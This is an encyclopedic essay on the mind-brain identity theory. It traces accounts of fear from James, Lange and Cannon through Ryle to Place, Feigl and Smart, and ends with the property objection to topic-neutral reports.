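# The Identity Theory of Mind: Fear, the Brain, and the Objection That It Omits Experience

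## Fear and the mind-body question before 1956

The identity theory of mind is the view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain or bodily state. If it is true, fear is a state of the nervous system in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. People knew lightning by its look and fear by its feel long before anyone knew the physics of either. The theory took its modern form in the 1950s, when the philosophers U.T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J.J.C. Smart argued that sensations are processes in the brain. Materialists liked its simplicity, because it leaves nothing mental outside the physical world. Critics object that creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state, and that a complete physiology of fear would still leave out how fear feels.

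The theory concerns mental states and processes. One can accept it without believing that the mind as a whole is the brain, or that a woman's mind weighs fifty ounces because her brain does, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*.

### A walker meets a bear

A walker on a forest path sees a bear a few yards ahead. She recognises the animal and believes she is in danger. Her heart races, her mouth goes dry, and she stops, then backs away. Researchers call measurable reactions like these defensive responses. Nerve cells in her brain fire in new patterns, and she feels afraid.

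People use one word for all these parts because they usually occur together, but they don't always. A cinema audience feels fear without believing that anything threatens it, and a hunter with a good rifle may meet the same bear with pleasure. Scientists have not agreed on which part is the fear. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, leading researchers still define fear in conflicting ways. Some reserve the word for the conscious state of a creature in danger, and others object that this makes fear in animals impossible to study.

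"Felt fear" here means the conscious experience of fear. Philosophers also speak of what it is like to be afraid, meaning how the experience feels to the one who has it. The mind-body question is hard to answer for felt fear because, while a racing heart and a step backwards are plainly physical events, it is much less clear what sort of thing the feeling is.

Suppose a laboratory found that a certain pattern of brain activity, call it N, occurs whenever someone feels afraid and never otherwise. This finding would fit three possibilities. N and the fear might have a common cause, just as low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. N might instead cause the fear, in which case they are two events. Or N might be the fear, a single event that the scientist detects with instruments and the frightened person feels. More recordings of the same kind would not settle which is true,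 so anyone who prefers identity needs a further argument, for instance that one event is a simpler supposition than two.

Identity here is strict, the relation a thing has only to itself. If *a* = *b*, then for every property *F*, *a* has *F* if and only if *b* has *F*. So if the walker's fear is N, and N takes place between her ears, her fear takes place between her ears. This sounds odd, but that does not refute it, because we can know something about a thing under one description and not under another. A visitor to a university may know that the professor of anatomy hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean of the medical school does, although the professor is the dean. Under this principle, opponents can still refute the theory by finding one genuine property that fear has and N lacks.

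"Fear" can also name either a kind or a single occurrence. The kind is a type, and the walker's fear at noon on Tuesday is a token of it, just as the word "bear" printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. Type identity equates fear itself with one physical kind, so every frightened creature must be in a state of that kind. Token identity claims only that each episode of fear is some physical event, so the walker's episode may have little physically in common with her dog's. "Identity theory" without qualification means the type version.

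Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything that exists is physical. It does not require that talk of fear be translatable into talk of electrons, just as it does not require this for talk of trees. Dualism is the view that minds, or the felt properties of experience, are something over and above the physical. René Descartes took consciousness to be immaterial. A more modest dualist can grant that the walker's experience is a brain process but add that this process has a felt property that physics does not cover. Any dualist can accept every correlation between fear and N, and a physicalist can reject type identity, so the dispute between physicalism and dualism needs separate treatment from the question of type identity.

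### James and Lange: fear as the feeling of a disturbed body

The example of the bear comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), he wrote that bodily changes directly follow the perception, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". On this view, a walker who meets a bear is afraid because she trembles, whereas common sense holds that she runs because she is afraid.

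James explained fear as an ordinary reflex whose bodily effects the brain then perceives. When a person sees a bear, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, registers the animal. Nerve currents then travel along inborn paths and alter the muscles, skin and internal organs, such as the heart and gut. Those parts send currents back to the cortex, which registers the changes, and this second perception combines with the first to turn seeing the bear into fearing it. James saw it as an advantage that his theory required no special brain centre for emotion. He limited the theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, rage and grief.

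Some of William James's evidence concerned the order of events. He observed that when a dark shape moves in the woods, the heart stops before any clear idea of danger can form. At seven or eight he had stirred a bucket of horse's blood with a stick out of curiosity and fainted, although he had never heard that the sight of blood could make anyone faint. A friend who suffered attacks of groundless dread told him that the dread went away as soon as he managed to breathe deeply and stand up straight.

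James rested his case on a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong fear of a bear, then take away the feeling of the quickened heart, shallow breath, trembling lips, weakened limbs, goose-flesh and stirring in the gut. He claimed that no fear would be left, only a cold judgement that the bear is dangerous and that it would be best to run.

This subtraction argument depends on introspection, and James admitted that some people he asked reported a different result. He also limited his conclusion, writing that emotion without any bodily feeling is inconceivable "for us" but not a contradiction in the nature of things. Even if fear disappears when the bodily feelings are taken away, this shows only that those feelings are necessary for fear, not that they are all there is to it. The cold judgement that remains may also be necessary, and feelings of trembling without it may not amount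 to fear.

The Danish physician Carl Georg Lange reached a similar view independently in 1885. If someone threatens me with a loaded pistol and I begin to tremble, he asked, does a mental event called terror come between the pistol and the trembling? He thought this extra event an unnecessary hypothesis. If the terrified man's pulse steadied, his colour returned and his voice became firm, Lange argued, nothing would remain of the terror. Unlike James, he distrusted introspection, since nobody can tell by inner inspection whether a feeling is bodily or purely mental. He relied instead on cases in which physical means alone produce or remove an emotion. Wine brings courage, potassium bromide allays fear, and the sound of a cannon frightens people even when they know the cannon poses no danger to them. He looked for the underlying cause in the vasomotor system, the nerves that widen and narrow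 the blood vessels. *Lange vs James on Emotion, Passion, and the Arts (2019)* makes a good case that the joint label "James–Lange theory" is misleading, because Lange was more cautious than James allowed and their explanations differed even for the primary emotions.

James was in a sense an early identity theorist, as his capital letters suggest, but he identified one mental thing with another: fear with a feeling of bodily change. The pounding heart causes that feeling but is not identical to it. The mind-body question therefore remains, though it now concerns what the feeling of a pounding heart is rather than what fear is. James seems to have been content with this. Replying to critics ten years later in *The Physical Basis of Emotion*, James (1894) denied that the theory had any general philosophical implications. It assumed that some nervous process accompanies emotion and specified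 that the process consists of incoming currents, both of which a dualist could accept.

In a passage that Lange's English translator appended to the text, the French psychologist Théodule Ribot complained that James and Lange still shared the dualist outlook of common opinion and had merely swapped cause and effect. He wanted to drop the idea that either emotion or bodily change causes the other, and to treat them as "a single occurrence expressed in two languages". This is close to the identity theory, though Ribot offered it as a better way of doing psychology and declined to argue the metaphysics.

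### Cannon's five objections

By the 1920s psychologists widely took the James–Lange theory for granted. In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (1927), the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon argued against the theory on physiological grounds. He concentrated on the viscera because James had traced the main part of felt emotion to them, and Lange had traced all of it to the circulation.

Cannon's most famous evidence came from surgery on animals. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and the vagus nerves of dogs, so that the brain received no signals from the heart, lungs, stomach, bowels or liver. One excitable dog still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear as before. When an attendant scolded her, her head sank, she looked away and her breathing grew uneasy, but her pulse did not change. Cannon and his colleagues J.T. Lewis and S.W. Britton removed from cats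 the entire sympathetic division of the nervous system, which drives the body's emergency reactions, and kept the cats healthy for many months. When a dog barked at them, the cats hissed, growled, drew back their ears and lifted a paw to strike, but their fur stayed flat. Cannon reasoned that animals like these should feel no emotion if Lange was right, and very little if James was right.

James's defenders had already answered Sherrington's version of this argument. The psychologist James Angell replied in 1916 that the dogs gave no evidence that visceral sensation plays no part in emotion, and the philosopher R.B. Perry added ten years later that nobody could tell whether the animals felt what they displayed. Angell also suggested that the displays might be habits built up by past emotions, which the brain could now produce without help from the body. Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind*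 (1921), said he had little competence in the matter but judged Angell's defence successful on the whole. The suggestion about habit is the weaker part of that defence, because Sherrington had pointed out that one of his dogs lost its bodily sensation at nine weeks, which leaves little time for acquiring emotional habits.

Perry's point is harder to answer, and Cannon conceded that there was no real basis for affirming or denying felt emotion in the animals. He still thought it significant that operations which should have destroyed the feeling left the fearful behaviour intact. This is weaker evidence than he supposed, for two reasons. On James's account the bodily reaction comes before the feeling, so James could accept fearful behaviour with little feeling behind it. And Cannon's own article describes people who display emotion with little or no feeling. Patients in the early stage of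 ether anaesthesia sob, shout and push the surgeon, and report afterwards that they knew nothing of it. People with pseudo-bulbar palsy, a condition in which brain damage impairs voluntary control of the face, have fits of laughter that they cannot stop, and may feel no amusement. If people can display emotion without feeling it, the dogs' display cannot prove that the dogs felt anything.

A test of James's theory required a subject who had lost bodily sensation but could still talk. James had asked for such a case in 1884 and agreed that strong emotion in a completely anaesthetic person would overthrow his theory. The reported cases were mixed. According to his doctor, a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had sensation only in one eye and one ear showed shame, anger and fear of punishment. James answered that nobody had asked the boy how he felt. In 1894 James discussed an Englishwoman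 with very extensive losses, whose doctor judged her emotions only a little less vivid than normal, but she had kept some visceral sensation. The French physician Sollier described a man of forty-four with almost no bodily sensation who said that he loved nobody and disliked nobody, but who often feared that his daughter might be dead. Sollier also used hypnosis to suggest numbness to two women, and reported that numbness of the viscera alone abolished emotion almost as thoroughly as total numbness did. James welcomed these results but cautioned that subjects under hypnosis may oblige the experimenter, and that the man's apathy may have come directly from his brain damage.

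Cannon next objected that the viscera respond in much the same way in very different states. The sympathetic nerves discharge as a unit while the adrenal glands release adrenalin into the blood. The heart speeds up, the arteries tighten, digestion stops, blood sugar rises and the pupils widen. All of this happens in both fear and rage, and most of it happens in fever, in cold, in the early stages of suffocation, and after too large a dose of insulin. If emotion were the feeling of the viscera, fear, rage and a chill should feel alike.

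Angell and Perry replied that the skeletal muscles are set differently in fear and in rage, and that we tell the two emotions apart by feeling this difference. This is a fair defense of James, who had included the muscles in his theory, but not of Lange, who had left them out. Cannon answered with the neurologist Henry Head's studies of patients with damage near the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. On the affected side of the body, these patients felt exaggerated pleasure or distress from warmth, pain and even music, but sensations of posture had no emotional tone for them at all. Cannon concluded that muscle sense lacks the emotional quality that Angell and Perry's reply requires. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one group of patients. Testing whether fear has its own bodily pattern requires measurements that were not made until later.

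Two further objections concerned the viscera. The first was that they are insensitive. The nerves that serve them may have only a tenth as many sensory fibres as outgoing ones, and surgeons can cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort. This contradicts James's assumption that we feel every bodily change the moment it occurs. The second was that the viscera respond slowly. Smooth muscle, the kind in the gut and blood vessels, took about a quarter of a second to begin contracting in cats and 0.85 of a second in dogs. Salivary glands took two to four seconds and gastric glands about six minutes. People often reacted with feeling to pictures of men and women within 0.8 of a second, which leaves no time for a signal to reach the organs, activate them and return.

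These are strong points against Lange, whose whole theory rested on blood vessels, but they only partly answer James. Cannon allowed that we feel the heart thump against the chest wall, and skeletal muscle reacts in under a thousandth of a second. Both objections therefore miss much of what James had listed for fear, particularly the pounding heart and the trembling. Mild responses to portraits are also poor evidence about terror.

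Cannon's last objection drew on experiments in which people were injected with adrenalin, which produces many of the visceral changes of strong emotion. The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón found that his subjects noticed palpitations, trembling, a tight throat and a dry mouth, and that some said they felt "as if afraid" while remaining calm. A smaller number developed a real emotion, usually sorrow, in some cases only after Marañón had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents. James had answered a similar argument in 1894, when a critic pointed out that shivering from cold does not frighten anyone. He replied that the bodily disturbance in such cases is incomplete because it lacks some visceral part that is hard to localise. This reply could be right, but it defends the theory by appealing to sensations nobody has identified. Marañón's results fit better with the view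 that fear includes both bodily feelings and a person's grasp of her situation. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer built a theory along those lines in 1962, also using adrenalin injections, but several attempts to repeat their experiment have failed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Cannon replaced the James–Lange theory with one centred on the thalamus. When the bear comes into view, neurons in and near the thalamus send signals down to the muscles and organs and up to the cortex, where they add an emotional quality to the bare perception. The walker trembles and feels afraid at almost the same time, and neither causes the other. Cats without a cortex showed a violent "sham rage", which subsided only when Cannon's colleague Philip Bard also removed the lower rear part of the thalamic region. Head's patients provided another argument against James–Lange. Their feelings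 were stronger on one side of the body, and the heart and stomach could not have caused this difference because they do not act separately on each side.

Cannon's account put the origin of fear inside the brain, where the identity theorists would later look for fear itself. But Cannon did not identify fear with a brain process. He described thalamic processes as a *source* of feeling and wrote of a quality *added* to sensation. Both are causal notions that treat the feeling as separate from the brain process.

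In the 1930s a few philosophers, including Moritz Schlick, Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach, considered the stronger claim that mental events are identical with physical events. Reichenbach compared a mental event to the unknown inner state of a photoelectric cell. We can pick out that state by the light that falls on the cell and the current that flows from it, and the state could still be physical. Carnap regarded the identity as a recommendation about language, not a question of fact. The psychologist E.G. Boring may have been the first to use the name "identity theory", in 1933.

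### Ryle: fear as a readiness to behave

The most influential attack on dualism in these years made almost no reference to the brain. In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle published *The Concept of Mind*, and philosophers came to credit him, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, with "the final nail in the coffin of Cartesian dualism". They took him to be offering philosophical behaviourism in its place, the view that to describe someone's mind is to describe how she behaves and would behave in other circumstances.

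The key notion is disposition. A sugar lump is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, to call the walker afraid of bears is to say that she would run if she met one, avoids the forest in spring and turns pale at the sound of a snapping branch. None of this reports a hidden event behind the behaviour. Ryle held that the word "emotion" covers several different things. He argued that motives, moods and agitations are propensities, and that only feelings, by which he meant things like throbs and pangs, are occurrences.

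The approach explains much that James's could not. A person remains afraid of bears while she is asleep and feels nothing. Other people can know that she is afraid, often better than she does, without observing her private experience. On this view, James seems to have misunderstood what kind of word "fear" is when he equated fear with a feeling.

But the walker on the path is terrified now, not merely prone to act in certain ways. Ryle had accounts of her character and her throbs, but as Stout objects in *Ryle's conceptions of emotional behaviour*, he had little to say about states between the two, such as being terrified of a librarian's disapproval. An episode of terror has an object and a felt quality, and it lasts for some time. It is hard to see how "would run if" statements could capture that, especially for someone who masters her fear, stands still and tells nobody.

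Among behaviourists, Ryle toyed with the idea that "I am in pain" is an avowal, a piece of behaviour like a wince, rather than a report of an inner state. By the same reasoning, when the walker tells somebody "I'm frightened", her words are behaviour like a whimper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea attractive but quite implausible. It does seem implausible, because the walker can say afterwards that the fear came on suddenly, was worst when the bear stood up, and ebbed before her hands stopped shaking. Unlike a whimper, these claims can be true or false.

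Ryle was partly aware that his treatment of inner experience was unsatisfactory. Smart, then at the University of Adelaide, had accepted the behaviourist account, including its avowals, and hoped that neuroscience and cybernetics would one day explain why people have the dispositions they have. But he could not refute his Adelaide colleague Place, who thought that Ryle's analysis failed to account for consciousness, sensation and mental imagery. Place proposed that these experiences are processes in the brain.

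## Place, Feigl and Smart, 1954 to 1959: sensations are brain processes

In 1954 Place, who worked in Smart's department at Adelaide, argued for his proposal in a series of discussions with Smart, C.B. Martin and D.A.T. Gasking, a visitor from Melbourne. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* came out of these discussions. The *British Journal of Psychology* received it in November 1954 and published it in 1956. In the acknowledgements Place thanked Martin for persistent criticism and Smart for moral support in "what often seemed a lost cause".

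Place agreed with Ryle that knowing, believing, wanting and intending could be explained as dispositions to behave. But he thought that explaining sensations, and the rest of the "intractable residue" of Ryle's analysis, unavoidably required some inner process. On this view, the walker's standing fear of bears is a disposition, while her terror on the path is an inner process. People who accepted inner processes usually thought this made them dualists, and Place wanted to show that it did not. He claimed only that "consciousness is a process in the brain" is a reasonable scientific hypothesis, which nobody can refute by logic alone.

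### Two uses of "is"

Most philosophers of the time thought that logic alone refuted the claim that sensations are brain processes. "I am frightened" does not mean "activity N is going on in my brain". The walker can say that she is frightened without having heard of neurons, and she does not learn that she is frightened the way a physiologist learns about N. The sentence "She is frightened, but nothing is going on in her brain" does not contradict itself either. Place made points of this kind himself about pains and sensations, but he denied that they prove the feeling and the brain process are two things.

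Place suspected that his opponents had confused two uses of the word "is", which he called the "is" of definition and the "is" of composition. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is a definition, and anyone who understands the words can see that it must be true. "His table is an old packing case" describes what the table is made of. We have to look at the table to find out whether it is true, and it might have been false. We can add "and nothing else" to either statement and still make sense, which we cannot do with an ordinary description such as "her hat is red". So we can state completely what a thing is without defining the word for it. We can suppose without contradiction that a man owns a table and no packing case, and yet his table may be a packing case.

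Place pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The statement about the table concerns one table, while his thesis concerns every state of consciousness. If all tables were packing cases, he thought, "table" would come to imply "packing case", as "red" implies "coloured". Because language usually works this way, we are usually right to infer that two kinds of thing are distinct when the words for them are unconnected in meaning. Place therefore had to explain why consciousness is an exception.

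Place compared consciousness to a cloud. Every cloud is a mass of water droplets or other particles and nothing else, yet "cloud" does not mean "mass of particles", and someone could suppose without contradiction that clouds consist of dense fibrous tissue. We have to stand well away from a cloud to see its shape, and we have to be inside it, where we call it fog, to see the droplets. The two expressions have kept separate meanings because nobody can make both observations at once. Place thought that consciousness and brain activity are related in the same way. The walker notices her fear by having it, and a physiologist observes her neurons with instruments. These procedures are so different that people could develop separate vocabularies for a single process.

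### Lightning and the tides

This removes an objection to the identity but gives no reason to believe it. An observer can walk into a cloud and see that it is made of droplets, but closer attention to a feeling never reveals nerve impulses. Place therefore chose lightning as his example. However closely we look at a flash, we do not see electric charges, yet we say the flash and the motion of charges are one event.

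Constant correlation does not entitle us to say that two things are identical. The psychologist Boring wrote in 1933 that "a perfect correlation is identity", a remark that Place recalled decades later in his encyclopedia entry *Identity Theories*. Place's counterexample was the tides, which vary with the phases of the moon. Nobody takes a record of tide levels for a record of the moon's phases. We say that they are two separate things, causally connected.

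Place argued that we treat two sets of observations as observations of the same event when the scientific ones, together with the relevant theory, immediately explain the everyday ones. For example, we identify lightning with a motion of electric charges through the air because that motion produces just the kind of visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash. The moon's motion explains tide measurements less directly, since the moon acts on the sea and the sea acts on the gauge, so we treat the moon's motion and the tide as separate events.

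The test requires physiologists to explain the walker's reports of fear. If N rose steeply when the bear appeared and peaked when it stood up, and physiologists could trace how N led her to say that her fear had done the same, Place would count N as her fear.

N is a problem for a dualist who thinks that the feeling itself makes her speak, because N already accounts for her speaking. An epiphenomenalist, who holds that feelings are real but have no effects, can say that N causes both the words and the feeling. N then explains the report, and the feeling is still a second event. Place's test is a good guide to when we in fact speak of one event. In the case of lightning, nothing is left over once physics has explained what people see. The two sides disagree about whether anything is left over in the case of fear.

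### The phenomenological fallacy

Place noticed that physiologists worried less about logic than about whether the brain could account for what people report about their experience. He quoted Sherrington, the physiologist whose dogs had figured in Cannon's case against James. Sherrington could follow sunlight by ordinary physical steps into the eye and on to electrical disturbances in the cortex. But he could not fit into this account the experience that follows, in which the self sees a bright disc in a domed sky, with no sign that any of this is inside a head. He concluded that there are probably two series of events, one physical and one mental, which sometimes interact.

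Place thought Sherrington had made a mistake that Place called the phenomenological fallacy. This is the mistake of supposing that when people describe how things look, sound or feel to them, they are describing the literal properties of objects on an inner cinema or television screen. For example, a person who looks at a bright light may then see a green after-image, a lingering patch of colour, although nothing green is in front of her and nothing green has appeared in her brain. If her report requires a green object, that object must be outside the physical world.

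Place replied that it requires no such object. We learn to recognise the colours of grass and traffic lights before we learn to talk about how things look to us, and we describe our experiences by referring to the things that normally cause them. To report a green after-image is to say that one is having the sort of experience one normally has when looking at a green patch of light. Similarly, to explain why a stationary light seems to move, a physiologist need only show that the brain process behind the report is the sort that normally occurs when a light really moves. It remains to explain how people learn to recognise when their usual descriptions do not fit, and to put "it seems" in front of those descriptions.

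Boring had missed this step. As Place recounted in *Identity Theories*, Boring apparently held that colours and smells are properties of experiences themselves, which committed him to brain events that are literally green or putrid.

People also describe fear in words borrowed from physical objects. If the walker says that dread sat in her stomach like a cold stone, nothing in N has to be cold or heavy. Place's diagnosis defeats the argument that experiences cannot be in the brain because nothing there has the right colour or temperature. It does less to resolve Sherrington's puzzle of why a disturbance in the cortex should be an experience at all, since Place's account of the after-image still contains the phrase "the sort of experience".

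### Feigl: raw feels and dangling laws

Herbert Feigl, who had studied under Schlick in Vienna and directed the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science, independently arrived at a similar theory. His *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* appeared in 1958 and again, with a postscript, in 1967. Its subject is "raw feels", a term he took from the psychologist E.C. Tolman for experiences simply as a person has them. A doctor can test whether a patient is gloomy by watching how the patient behaves, but the patient has the gloom and can report it directly. Feigl held that raw feels are identical with certain aspects, presumably patterns, of processes in the nervous system. His examples included anger and anxiety, so his thesis covers felt fear.

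Feigl also gave the identity theorists their best-known phrase against dualism, nomological "danglers". "Nomological" means having to do with laws of nature. Scientists can derive many laws from others, as they derive the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules, and the laws together form a kind of net. If felt fear were distinct from N, there would have to be a further law that felt fear occurs whenever N does. Feigl called such laws danglers because they would hang loose from the net, since we could not derive them from any future physics or biology. This law would also connect an event that anyone can check to one that, on the dualist's own account, only the person feeling it could ever confirm.

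Identity would eliminate these laws. Feigl took his model of how scientists discover identities partly from medicine. Doctors once used "general paresis" for whatever produced a certain group of symptoms. Later they found a spiral bacterium in the nerve tissue of these patients and came to treat its presence as the criterion of the disease, even in someone without many of the usual symptoms. Feigl expected concepts such as drive and memory trace to change in the same way once neurophysiologists knew enough.

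Feigl saw that raw feels do not quite fit this pattern. A doctor infers a disease from its signs, but the walker does not infer from evidence that she feels afraid. The experience, he wrote, "is not evidenced, it is evident!" He illustrated the best possible evidence for the identity with an imaginary "autocerebroscope", a device that shows people their own nerve currents on a screen. Someone attending to her growing anger would see the currents intensify with the feeling. This would still be a correlation, and an epiphenomenalist would predict it too.

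Feigl held that physical science describes things through their connections with what we can observe, and leaves open what they are like in themselves. He thought we know what some of our own brain processes are like because we have them, and that the feeling is what the neurophysiologist's term refers to. On this view, people who object that grey tissue cannot be anxiety confuse the process with how a brain looks to someone looking into an open skull. This is a good reply to a common intuition, but Feigl's view makes the felt quality part of what the brain process is, and a critic may ask whether physics can then describe the process completely.

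Feigl admitted in 1967 to having "second and third thoughts", but he still thought the basic view plausible if someone could state it more carefully, so Place went too far when he later called this a recantation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* adds that by 1967 Feigl felt drawn to Paul Feyerabend's more radical proposal, that people might in time give up their present mental concepts for better ones.

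### Smart and the argument from simplicity

Smart resisted Place's identity theory until the autumn of 1957, when he accepted it while teaching a graduate class on Ryle and Wittgenstein at Princeton. He invited objections to the theory and answered eight of them in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959).

Smart's main reason for believing the theory was Occam's razor, the principle that we should not suppose more kinds of thing than we need. Science seemed to be showing that organisms, including humans, were physico-chemical mechanisms, and Smart found it "frankly unbelievable" that sensations should be the one exception. He argued that saying sensations merely correlate with brain processes would not remove the exception, because a correlation needs two things. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but cannot correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself.

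Smart took over Feigl's word "danglers", though he applied it to the sensations and not to the laws linking them to the brain. He argued that a law linking a feeling to a configuration of billions of neurons would resemble nothing else in science. Someone might compare such laws to those of electromagnetism, which were also new and could not be derived from Newton's mechanics. Smart agreed that physicists would discover more ultimate laws, but he expected these to relate simple things such as particles. He conceded that all this was "largely a confession of faith".

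Smart defended strict identity, the relation between 7 and the smallest prime greater than 5. He contrasted it with the sense in which a successful general is the same person as the boy who once stole apples, since the general and the boy are different stages of one life. Place had preferred to speak of composition. In *Identity Theories* he weighed the two formulations and decided that they complement each other. Composition gives the closer parallel with science, as when we say that water consists of H2O. But a heap of parts is not yet the thing they make up, so talk of composition may leave room to argue that a mind is more than its parts, a claim that strict identity rules out.

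Place had called his thesis a scientific hypothesis. Smart disagreed. He wrote that observation can show whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the liver, and that the answer is the brain. But he admitted that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He compared epiphenomenalism to the hypothesis of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with its fossils and eroded rocks already in place. No evidence can count against Gosse's hypothesis, yet no scientist takes it seriously, because it leaves millions of facts, such as the shape of pterodactyl bones, unexplained. Smart thought that epiphenomenalism likewise requires us to accept its psychophysical laws without explanation.

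Place replied in 1960 that Smart had conceded too much. He argued that philosophers must first settle the criteria for judging that two sets of observations are of the same event, but that whether any bodily process meets those criteria is then a matter of fact, and nobody had yet found one that did. Smart has the stronger position against the epiphenomenalist, because N would explain the walker's reports whether it was her fear or merely caused it. In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, written fifty years after Smart's paper, Polger reports that many philosophers now agree with Smart that theories of this kind do not compete the way empirical hypotheses do.

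Smart's comparison of dualism with Gosse's account of fossils is less persuasive than the concession he makes alongside it. A geologist who rejects Gosse gives up nothing he has observed, since the ordinary history of the earth explains the same fossils. Dualists say that we observe the feel of fear itself, so a theory gains no credit for simplicity by omitting it. Smart partly anticipated this objection. He conceded that his conclusion holds only if no cogent philosophical argument forces us to be dualists, which makes simplicity a tie-breaker and means that his case depends mostly on his replies to objections. Simplicity also gives us no reason to accept *type* identity in particular, because a physicalist who accepts only token identity adds no non-physical events either.

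The worry about queer laws also has a direct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers supposes that felt qualities consist of simpler "proto-qualia", and that the basic laws link these with the basic physical entities. Such laws would relate simple things to simple things, as Smart wanted, but something like experience would then exist throughout nature.

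### Peasants, planets and stone

Smart's first objector points out that an illiterate peasant can talk perfectly well about his aches while knowing nothing of neurophysiology, and that Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body, so it is hard to see how either could be talking about brain processes. Smart replied with the example of late risers in New Zealand who know Venus only as the Evening Star, and early risers in England who know it as the Morning Star. Both groups refer to the same planet, and neither needs to know that they do. In the same way, the walker can refer to N all her life as "fear". The reply is surely right, and it defeats every argument that infers what feelings are from what people know about them.

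The fourth objection is that an after-image is not in physical space, whereas a brain process is. Smart answered that he was identifying the experience of having an after-image with a brain process, not the after-image itself. Strictly speaking, he held, there are no after-images, only experiences of having them. In the same way, the monster in a nightmare does not exist, but the dreamer's terror of it can still be an event in her brain.

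The sixth objection is that experiences are private. Several people can observe the same brain process, and any of them can be mistaken about it, but nobody else can have my experience or correct my sincere report of it. Smart replied that this reflects a rule of language. Until the brain-process theory is much better developed, our only way of telling what Smith is experiencing is to ask him, so we accept what he says.

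In 1962 Kurt Baier asked what we should say if a brain scientist contradicted someone who claimed to be in pain. Smart first thought such a conflict unlikely, then allowed that even sincere reports are not completely immune to correction. In 1970 C.V. Borst raised a difficulty with relying on this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If scientists could freely overrule people's reports, it is hard to see how they could have established which brain processes go with which experiences. Place's later solution in *Identity Theories* is neater. What a person knows depends on the description under which he knows it, as with the visitor who knew about the professor's hiccups but not the dean's. So the walker may have a special way of knowing her fear as fear, but no special way of knowing it as N.

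The seventh objection Smart considers is that one can imagine being turned to stone and still having aches and images. Smart replied that he could equally imagine that lightning is not electrical, or that the Evening Star is not the Morning Star, though both identities are true. He concluded that being able to imagine such things shows only that the words differ in meaning. This reply depends on treating the identity of sensations with brain processes as contingent, meaning that it is true but might have been false. Place and Feigl did too because, as Polger explains, all three assumed that a necessary truth must be knowable without observation. Saul Kripke later attacked the idea of contingent identity, and with it this reply.

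### The property objection

Smart was least confident of his reply to the third objection, which came from the philosopher Max Black and which Smart called the strongest he had to deal with. The objection grants that the experience and the brain process are one event. But we can discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star only because we can pick out the planet by two different properties, being bright in the morning sky and being bright in the evening sky. To discover that fear is N, we must likewise be able to pick out the event as fear without relying on what we know of N. We seem to do this by how it feels. If that feeling is a property of the event and is missing from the physiological description, the identity theorist has eliminated non-physical events but not non-physical properties. The modest dualist holds this view, accepting that fear is a brain process but adding that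 it has a felt side.

Smart answered that when people report experiences they do not mention any such property. Someone who says that she sees a yellowish-orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on in her which is like what goes on when she is awake, has her eyes open, and really sees an orange in good light. Smart called these words topic-neutral. Ryle had used the term for words such as "if" and "because", which give no clue to the subject of a conversation, but Smart meant more narrowly that the words leave open whether what is going on is physical. In the same way, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that "someone is in the room" when that someone is a doctor. The event has properties, and if the theory is true they are all physical, but the speaker does not need to know what they are, because she says only that the event is like certain others.

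The argument then depends on whether a person can tell that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect. Smart said he was not sure. People can do this with faces, and often see a family resemblance they cannot describe.

### A neutral report of fear

Smart's formula doesn't work for fear, because fear depends on what a person makes of the situation. Applied to the walker, the formula would give something like this: "There is something going on in me which is like what goes on in me when I am awake, my eyes are open, and there is a bear in front of me." Nearly everyone who sees an orange in good light has much the same visual experience, but the hunter with the rifle sees the bear and is delighted.

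In *Identity Theories*, Place offered a second pattern, in which a person compares what is going on in her with what typically goes on when she is inclined or tempted to do something. We can use it to write a better report: "Something is happening in me now that resembles what typically happens in me when I believe that something is about to hurt me and I am strongly inclined to get away from it." The belief and the inclination raise no new difficulty for Place or Smart, who at this time explained both as dispositions. The walker can say this without having heard of neurons, and a dualist and a materialist could both accept it.

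The description also has to avoid words like "frightening". M.C. Bradley objected in 1963 that Smart's attempt to describe colour experiences without mentioning colours was circular. A description of fear that mentioned "frightening things" would be openly circular, since frightening things are those that cause fear.

Chalmers argued in 1996 that topic-neutral reports face a dilemma. If "something is going on" covers every kind of process, the report is too weak, since all sorts of things are going on in a person at any time. If it covers only experiences, the report is no longer neutral, and the identity does not follow. Smart replied in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory by stressing the word "typically". His heart pumps blood while he has a yellow after-image, but it pumps blood at other times too, so this is not what typically goes on when he sees yellow.

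That may work for after-images, but it works badly for fear. A pounding heart and a dry mouth are typical of danger. Marañón's adrenalin subjects had many of these symptoms, and those who felt only "as if afraid" had noticed the likeness, yet they were calm. So the neutral report can be true of someone who is not frightened, and we must say how her state has to resemble the states typical of danger. If we say "in how it feels", Chalmers will reply that we have put the experience back without analysing it.

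Smart's best reply is to leave the shared feature unspecified. The walker's brain may respond to a physical feature that her present state shares with earlier fears and that the adrenalin subjects lacked, and this may be enough for her to classify the state as fear without knowing what the feature is. Her report is consistent with this. But critics think she sorts her states by how they feel, and that she is aware of the feeling and not just of an unexplained resemblance. If they are right, the property objection stands.

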